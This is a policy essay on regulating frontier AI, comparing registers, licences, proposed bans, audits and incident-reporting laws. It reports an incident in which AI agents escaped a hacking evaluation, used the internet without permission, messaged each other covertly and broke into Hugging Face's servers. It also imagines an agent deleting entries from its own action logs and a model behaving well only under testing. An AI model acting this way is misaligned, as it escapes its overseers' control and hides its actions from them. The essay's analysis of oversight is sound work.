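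Identifiers would have helped less at Hugging Face. By Perez's count, four days passed before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and an ID on the agents' traffic could have saved that time. But those agents were breaking into servers, and an intruder can leave its ID out. Refusing unidentified visitors does not stop those that get in through a software flaw.

### What a register would miss

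Secret models are the most serious gap, since an unreleased model has no customers to check its registration. New York's law addresses this gap better than Hadfield's proposal because it covers developing and operating a model as well as deploying one. Under that law, the state would have known that OpenAI was a frontier developer and whom to call, but not that the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion existed. A developer determined to hide will not register, so an authority would have to find it by other means, such as records of chips. Mandatory registration would still help after that, because the authority could act on the missing registration without first proving that the model is dangerous.

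It is also difficult to decide which modified models should need their own entries. Registering every version would fill the register with trivial variants, but without any new entries for modified models, an entry could describe a model quite unlike the one in use. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a developer to count later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. However, it defines a frontier developer by the compute that a person has used or intends to use, so a company that uses little compute to retrain someone else's frontier model probably does not have to register. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

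AI agents can multiply faster than a government office could register them. If an agent starts ten others, and each new agent does the same, three rounds produce 1,110 new agents. Deployers would therefore have to issue IDs automatically, while the government registered the deployers. That works for a cloud company with millions of customers, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home is their own deployer and may issue no IDs.

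Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that tracing each action to a human will not be enough, because people will not closely supervise agents that run for months. They also want the law to influence the agents directly, which requires knowing which copies act together. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power, and only agents with its digital certificate could act in its name. A court could fine the corporation without deciding whether eighteen copies are one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues expect the managing agents to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since any others might waste or steal the corporation's resources. The scheme depends on agents needing property that the law recognises, and an agent running on stolen computing power would have much less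 to lose.

Entries also go out of date. Renewal every two years is reasonable for a company's address but far too infrequent for a description of what its models can do. Developers and the office will sometimes disagree about which changes are material. Checking a model's status at every request would show whether its registration was still valid, but not whether the registered information was still true.

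Finally, a register is a target for theft. New York's basic filing contains little that a spy would want. The summaries of internal risks are more sensitive, and the law restricts access to them and exempts them from public-records requests. Hadfield's registry would hold training methods and known dangerous abilities for every leading developer in one place. Legal confidentiality doesn't guarantee that such records stay secret. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the records of some 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Sharing records adds to the risk, even through a secure channel like the one that *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes for the states. Registers of agents also carry a risk for users, because attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and the people behind them.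 *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of how designers could prevent this.

### From registration to a licence

A registrant has to provide information, whereas an applicant for a licence has to meet a condition, such as passing a test. Opponents worry that registration will turn into licensing. Hadfield agrees that it could, and told an audience in 2023 that registration "evolves to a licensing regime" as the authority adds requirements. This would require few changes to the system, because once customers have to check the register, an official who can refuse an entry can keep a model off the market.

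Existing law uses the word "registration" both for recording something and for approving it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission registers shares without judging whether they are a good investment, but the Environmental Protection Agency registers a pesticide only after finding that it will not cause unreasonable harm. China's generative AI filing is close to the pesticide model, and Hadfield describes the standard behind its question bank as one that governs licensing. New York's registration clause does not let the office reject a developer because its models are dangerous. The office could perhaps demand test results as part of the filing, but requiring a developer to pass the tests would probably take a new law. A legislature that wants a register without a licence could make the limit explicit by requiring the authority to accept every complete and truthful filing and by leaving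 suspensions to a court.

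## Should the most capable systems need a licence, or be banned?

A developer that needs a licence must get permission before it acts. Governments already regulate new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors this way. The closest existing example for AI is China's clearance of public generative AI services, though it does not cover training or private use. Several American and British proposals would require permission before training begins. Under a ban, a developer could not get permission whatever evidence it offered.

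### How a licence would work

The proposals leave many details open, so the steps here draw on their common features and on practice in other industries. In this example, a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a country that requires permission for runs above 10²⁵.

1. Before training, the company tells the authority how much computation it will use, what abilities it expects, how it will protect the weights and how it would halt the run. The model does not exist yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller models built the same way.
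2. The company submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It might argue that the model will be unable to break out of its test environment, or that monitoring would catch it if it tried. Officials and outside auditors look for gaps.
3. If they are satisfied, the authority grants a training licence with conditions. The company might have to stop at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and again at 10²⁶ to test the unfinished model, and continue only if the results match its predictions.
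4. The finished model needs a second permission before anyone uses it, even inside the company, since the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was one that OpenAI had not released.
5. The licence expires after a fixed period, or when the company changes the model substantially. If new evidence undermines the safety case, the authority can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence. Revocation leaves the weights intact, so legislators also have to decide whether the company must lock them away or destroy them.

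Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, gives the reason for judging a model before it is built instead of waiting to test the finished system in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. Once a company has built a system at great cost, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal or leak it. An official who refuses permission at that stage has to write off billions of dollars that others have spent.

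### Who has to prove what

A licensing requirement makes the developer show that a model is safe, whereas a government without one usually has to show that a model is dangerous in order to stop it. This changes the result only when the evidence is unclear, because a model that would otherwise go ahead then has to wait. Unclear evidence could well be normal for a system more capable than the people testing it.

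The law must also specify how much proof of safety is enough. Aguirre wants the most capable systems to come with quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability. Suppose an authority would accept at most one catastrophic failure in a million tasks. If the failure rate is p, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Testers would therefore need about three million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the system meets the limit, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Even then, a model that can detect testing could behave well in every trial but not in real use.

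Aircraft engineers have a similar problem, because regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can fly a prototype for that long. The engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of the parts. Neural networks have no parts with known failure rates, so the developer of a superintelligent system would need another kind of evidence, which nobody has yet identified.

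### Three licensing schemes

Aguirre proposes tiers of licences according to a system's capability. Developers in the lowest tier would only have to notify the authority, while those in the highest would have to provide the guarantees before starting development. Officials would grant licences for both development and deployment based on safety cases and independent audits.

Aguirre expects AI to advance faster than such a system can be set up, so he adds two measures that could start sooner. The first is strict liability for AI systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality. Their developers would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. A developer could escape this rule by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

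The second is a cap on computation that no licence could lift, starting at 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ operations a second while it runs. The speed limit is the combined speed of about 250,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples. Aguirre concedes that better algorithms might require a lower cap. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the cap would have to be lowered often to keep its effect.

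ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for British politicians, would turn the government's AI Security Institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Cloud providers and data centres with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product did not make the model significantly more capable.

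A data centre running at the compute-licence threshold of 10¹⁷ operations a second would take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so nobody could quickly train a model above that threshold on a single unlicensed site. But 10¹⁷ operations a second requires only about 250 of the example chips, so many universities and medium-sized companies would need a compute licence. A developer could also try to split a training run among several sites below the compute threshold, which is one reason for the customer checks.

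ControlAI would also set rules for AI systems of any size: they must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and they "should not improve or develop other AI systems". Developers already use their models to write code for the next ones, so enforcing the second rule literally would stop ordinary work at every large laboratory.

Only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has reached a legislature. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, it would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. This resembles a licence, but officials could not refuse a system that did badly in testing. The programme would only give the developer a report on the risks. The bill also sets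 no deadline for completing a test, so a developer that cooperated could apparently release its model while testing continued. Use inside the company does not count as deployment.

The bill might lead to real licensing, because within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a full licensing regime in a 2023 framework, so the later bill is either a retreat from that proposal or a first step towards it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the second view and praises the bill for building up understanding now so that Congress can act later. MIRI has long warned that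 superintelligence could end in human extinction, so its support suggests that even people who want much stronger measures see some use in collecting evidence.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House has chosen voluntary cooperation. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after delaying an expected order the month before over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Developers may choose whether to submit new frontier models for review by federal cybersecurity agencies. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes this clause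 to the administration's concern for American competitiveness.

The clause does not stop Congress from creating a licence, and a president probably could not create a general one without Congress anyway. The voluntary scheme may also become more demanding. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and says the framework could lead to more. Officials who regularly see models before release will notice when a company stops sending them.

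The export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in the same month had much the same effect as revoking a licence, although Anthropic had never needed one. A licensing statute could at least set out the grounds for such a decision and a right of appeal, which is a point in its favour even for companies that dislike licensing.

### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon. In effect, this is a licence with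 two conditions that nobody can meet at present. The statement does not name anyone to judge when they have been met, and scientists are unlikely to agree soon that the danger has passed because they still disagree about whether it exists.

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced systems before licensing them. The pause would begin immediately for systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Stan reports that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had filled its posts and issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

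Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to twenty years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", in which the state dissolves them. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built anyway.

The bill makes the length of the pause depend on how quickly the government acts. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its 22 component agencies within about four months of its creation in November 2002, but an AI department would have no comparable agencies to absorb. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it sooner by issuing minimal rules. Development would also continue below the threshold, where better methods would let developers do more with the same computation. This progress would probably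 be slower during a pause because researchers could not test their ideas in the largest runs.

Alex Sobel's bill in the United Kingdom contains no licence for superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as the first step towards an international agreement and credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write it. The published draft makes it an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would confiscate the weights, training data and specialised hardware involved, and normally order their destruction. Intending to produce benefits or following a voluntary safety code would be no defence to a charge of intentional development.

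The draft also restricts three kinds of precursor. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against improving dangerous AI skills such as hacking. Large suppliers of AI computing power would keep a register of their customers. Automated AI research, which includes letting AI systems choose research methods or designs that no human has approved before each important stage, would be a crime with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London who left an agent to design and run its own training experiments overnight could therefore face life in prison. That is a severe penalty for an increasingly routine practice, but it follows from the drafters' fear that AI systems will improve themselves faster than anyone can supervise.

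Finally, the government would have a duty to seek a treaty that bans superintelligence worldwide, hold at least one ministerial meeting on this every six months, and report to Parliament every year. A court could check whether the meetings took place, but no statute can make other countries agree to a treaty.

| Proposal or measure | Formal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aguirre's tiered licences | Proposal in an essay |
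| ControlAI's three licences | Campaign group's proposal |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Introduced on 29 September 2025 and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee; a tracker of U.S. Senate bills showed no later action in June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since 2 June 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Public statement without legal force |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Introduced on 23 September 2026, when it did not yet have a number |
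| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Introduced on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill |

Both American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Sanders-Casar bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, did not endorse the Sanders-Casar bill and asked for "a more measured approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government is exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Sobel belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules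 on the most powerful AI, which is a weaker commitment than voting for the British bill.

### The case for waiting for proof

Supporters of prior permission point out that nobody knows how to demonstrate control over a system that outperforms its overseers at nearly everything. Society can correct mistakes in most products after release, but if a superintelligent system escaped control and resisted correction, there might be no second chance. The developer would be taking that risk on behalf of everyone, including people who never agreed to it. It therefore seems reasonable that the developer should have to prove it can control the system before going ahead.

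The bill's sponsors also argue that companies can't be left to decide for themselves when to stop. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if safety fell behind, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. The companies could answer that the conditions for stopping have not arisen, but the sponsors object to each company judging that for itself while its competitors continue.

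Some people inside the industry agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill and told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke in a personal capacity, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their endorsements count against the idea that only outsiders who misunderstand the technology want a ban, though both could still be wrong about the risk.

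Toys, furniture and most software reach the market without prior approval, so Casar's remark that voluntary commitments are not how things work "in any other industry" goes too far. Governments reserve licences for products that can do great harm before anyone can react. Superintelligence would clearly belong in that group if the supporters are right about it. Today's models are a harder case, because people have been able to contain their failures so far. Licensing them makes most sense if a training run could produce a much more dangerous system than its developer expected.

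### What would delay cost?

Opponents reply that delay would also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligent system might help to cure. If we assume, very generously, that it would prevent half of all deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 8.2 billion deaths. Waiting a year would therefore save lives on average if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by 8.2 billion). Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, and thinks a year of safety research would cut it by a twentieth, or 0.5 percentage points, should choose to wait.

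The calculation counts only people alive now. Giving weight to future generations strengthens the case for waiting if waiting lowers the risk, and the main disagreement is over whether it does. A year's delay may not lower the risk if another country builds the system in the meantime, or if researchers can learn to control powerful systems only by building them. Casar acknowledges that this is why some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement.

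Regulation can also outlast its justification. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, while coal plants kept polluting the air. High construction costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of that gap, but the licensing system's delays and extra requirements also made reactors more expensive.

Supporters reply that most of the benefits do not depend on superintelligence. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program that helped win its developers a Nobel Prize, took well under a thousandth of 10²⁵ operations to train. This reply is good for specialised tools but weaker for general-purpose models, which are increasingly used for scientific research, because the pause would stop them from improving above the threshold.

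### Would licences protect the largest companies?

The cost of applying for a licence can be a heavier burden for smaller companies. If an application costs $20 million in staff, audits and legal fees, a company that earns $500 million a year spends 4 per cent of its revenue on it, while one that earns $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent. Critics have suspected since 2023 that large developers know this. In May of that year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. According to Fortune, Trump has resisted recent calls for more oversight from industry leaders including Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk.

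A high threshold answers the objection at first. At the rental prices in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and a company that can pay for one can also afford a $20 million application. But after two years of sixfold annual improvement, the same capability would require less than $4 million of computation. If the regulator then lowered the threshold to keep covering dangerous models, the application would cost about five times as much as the training. If it left the threshold unchanged, small companies would avoid both the fee and the safety checks. Publicly funding small applicants' audits would reduce this problem, and a regulator could require less from a company that copies an approved design.

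A pause could limit competition in a different way if it let existing companies keep selling their current models, because newcomers could not train rivals until it ended. But the largest developers spend the most on new models and would lose the most if they could not train them. A bill under which those companies could be dissolved also seems unlikely to be a plan to protect them.

### Can officials judge safety?

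A licensing authority needs staff who understand the systems well enough to find mistakes in a safety case. Laboratories can pay such people far more than a government can, and the laboratories also hold most of the evidence, so the authority tends to rely on the applicant. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A licence can make matters worse if the public and investors treat it as proof that a product is safe.

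Supporters reply that if nobody can judge whether a superintelligent system is safe, nobody should have permission to build one. That is consistent, but it leaves little difference between a licence and a ban, because an honest regulator would have to refuse every application. The remaining difference is who can later allow such a system. A regulator can grant a licence on the strength of a new safety case, under pressure from a company or a president, whereas only a legislature can repeal a statutory ban, and it has to do so in public. The legislative route seems better for a decision of this size because it is slower and more visible.

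Even without fully judging whether a frontier model is safe, officials can check whether its weights are well protected, whether the developer tested it at the agreed points and whether the developer can stop a training run. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that a model is safe, but a small office could enforce them, and a developer that fails them has little claim to be trusted with a more powerful model.

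### Who would hold the power?

A licensing authority would decide who may own the most powerful technology in the world. It could favour companies that support the government or punish those that criticise it. English governments used printing licences to suppress dissent until Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. Even if the authority were honest, any superintelligence it permitted would be in the hands of a few companies and the state.

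Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made the best-known case for wide distribution. In his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that when everyone has access to similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold off small malicious actors. He extended the idea in his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, saying he wanted individuals to have a superintelligence that they direct towards their own goals. He contrasted this with plans to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, but accepted that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

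This could work where AI helps defenders as much as attackers. That may be true in computer security, where the owner of a system can find and repair flaws first. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because one group of attackers needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect the disease, make a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people.

Aguirre disputes Zuckerberg's more basic assumption that people who own a superintelligence will be able to direct it. In his view, such a system would absorb power instead of granting it to its owner. Distributing it widely would then create many uncontrolled systems, and restricting it to a government would create at least one. If he is right, only a ban that also covers the state deals with both dangers. The British draft explicitly applies its prohibitions to the Crown. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such provision, and would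 let the government collect developers' weights and study nationalisation.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between preparing for an all-powerful superintelligence and leaving things as they are. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Their priorities are institutional reform and society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is valuable regardless of who launched the attack or which model they used, even if the licensing authority didn't know the model existed.

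Their argument weakens both the case for an immediate ban and the complaint about delay. If hospitals, courts and companies need years to make use of the models they already have, a pause in building stronger ones would do less harm than estimated earlier. Resilience and licensing can also coexist, and a government that doubts its ability to license well has more reason to invest in resilience. They conflict only over a system able to defeat every defence at once. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that anyone will build one, whereas supporters of a ban think that even a small chance is enough to require permission first.

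## What can audits and incident reports tell a regulator?

A register entry or a licence application is the developer's own account of its work. A regulator can check that account by having an outside auditor examine it and by requiring the company to report failures as they happen. So far, American states have mostly passed laws requiring reports rather than audits.

### Three examinations called an audit

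A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. If the company has promised to test whether its model can help with biological weapons before each release, the auditor asks for the test records and checks that the dates precede the release. The audit doesn't assess whether the test was any good. A company can therefore pass easily by promising little, and a company that fails can weaken its plan and pass the next year.

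A model evaluation tests the system itself, for instance by giving it a computer network to break into. The US Commerce Department has a centre for this work. It can examine models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web reports that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that the public never saw. Developers often submit versions with reduced safeguards, because evaluators learn little about whether a model can do a dangerous task if it refuses to try.

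An inspection of a company's internal use and security covers who can copy the weights, which systems the agents can reach, and what staff do when a monitoring tool raises an alarm.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the choice matters. OpenAI was already evaluating its models' hacking skills, and the agents escaped from that evaluation. A compliance audit would have helped only if OpenAI's plan specified what on-call staff had to do after an alert like the one on 27 June. An inspector with access to internal records could have learned that agents had used the internet without permission a month before that alert, and asked what had changed since.

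### What the states require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and uses independent assessments. The law does not require the company to hire an auditor. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

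New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the only one of the three laws to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has told its officials to study whether independent verification would work. Therefore, no compulsory audit of a frontier developer will have taken place under state law before 2028.

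### One incident report, from discovery to file

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, staff at a Californian developer find that a programming agent they use has been deleting entries from the logs of its actions. Nobody had asked it to do this or was testing for such behaviour.

1. The company decides whether this is a "critical safety incident". California's definition covers theft of or tampering with weights, and loss of control, but only if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the last of these could fit the deleted logs, and the company's lawyers may argue that it doesn't.
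2. If the incident qualifies, the company must report it by 16 March to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. The duty applies to all frontier developers, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, and not only to large ones. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, according to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.
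3. The state may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Members of the public cannot obtain it through a records request.
4. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company failed to report, made false statements or broke its own framework.

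In New York, the same company would have until 4 March to send the report to the state's AI office. Repeat violations there can cost up to $3 million each.

Neither statute authorizes the office that receives the report to order the company to shut the agent down. An official alarmed by the report could call the governor or a federal agency, but either would need authority under another law to act. The Commerce Department relied on such authority when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

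The deadlines could have made a difference at OpenAI if the alert of 27 June had been reportable. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, more than a week before the agents began trying to get out, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, at about the time they entered Hugging Face's servers. But the alert was very unlikely to meet California's definition, because nobody had been hurt. The completed attack injured no one either, so OpenAI might have had to report it only if the agents' unauthorised messages to one another counted as deceiving the company.

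This seems too narrow for a law meant to give early warning. American aviation collects reports of near misses as well as accidents. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI office that received near-miss reports from every large developer could notice that three companies had seen the same failure, which none of them could know alone. California allows the public to submit reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but it did not know whose agents were involved.

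### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
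- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and AI leaders arranges risk controls much as banks do, but it creates no legal duties. Its auditors report to the company's board, and no regulator receives their findings. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as calling the accord "morally binding" and saying the companies would be "policing each other".

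The accord also leaves open who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or leave the largest risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the objection is sound, because an outside report is of little use to a customer who cannot tell what the auditor examined.

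Dario Amodei had made a more demanding proposal on 12 September. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for coordinated checks on capabilities and for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the laboratories. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator arrangement. An evaluator who is there every day could see an alert arrive and ask why the test is still running, while a visiting auditor mostly sees what the company has prepared.

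American bank supervisors station examiners at the largest banks, with a legal right to inspect the banks' records. An evaluator embedded in an AI company without such a right depends on the company's continued goodwill. Perez therefore wants the law to give authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system. Supervisors who have access can still fail to act in time. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings outstanding, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

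### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for audits is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It had six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the two American bills on superintelligence, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law by then.

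The bill would require all frontier developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Its definition of a serious incident includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Large developers would also have to get a compliance audit every year and publish a redacted copy.

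The very largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the department. This verifier would judge whether the company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it, and would also examine internal use. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company would have less opportunity to get the findings softened.

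If one of these audits found an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings.

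| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | State AI office | Commerce Department |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers, plus continuing assessment of the largest |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Temporary orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
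| Highest fine for reporting failures | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

The weakest part of the bill is its standard for the verifiers, who would have to decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier values the benefits at $300 billion and the damage from a catastrophe at $10 trillion. A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe has an expected cost of $200 billion, so the model passes. At 4 per cent the expected cost is $400 billion, so the model fails. Nobody can measure such a probability closely enough to tell 2 per cent from 4, and many people would refuse a 2 per cent risk of a $10 trillion disaster whatever the benefits.

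### A federal floor or a federal ceiling?

Congress can override, or "preempt," state laws. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" bars them from requiring more. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

The meaning of "new" here is unclear. The July summary from Trahan's office says the clause targets state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, says it would override new state laws, which might leave those three unaffected. Under another summary, which Trahan published on 19 November, the bill would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. No bill text had followed by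 late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). This argument is weak for incident reports, since a company can send much the same facts to three offices with little extra work. It is stronger for audits, because three states could make a developer pay three firms to examine the same safety plan against different criteria.

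Critics attacked the override in an earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping override would make it harmful on balance. That objection applies less strongly to the FRONTIER Act, whose override is limited to three subjects, than to the June draft, which would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate AI development. But Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject any bill that makes federal standards a ceiling.

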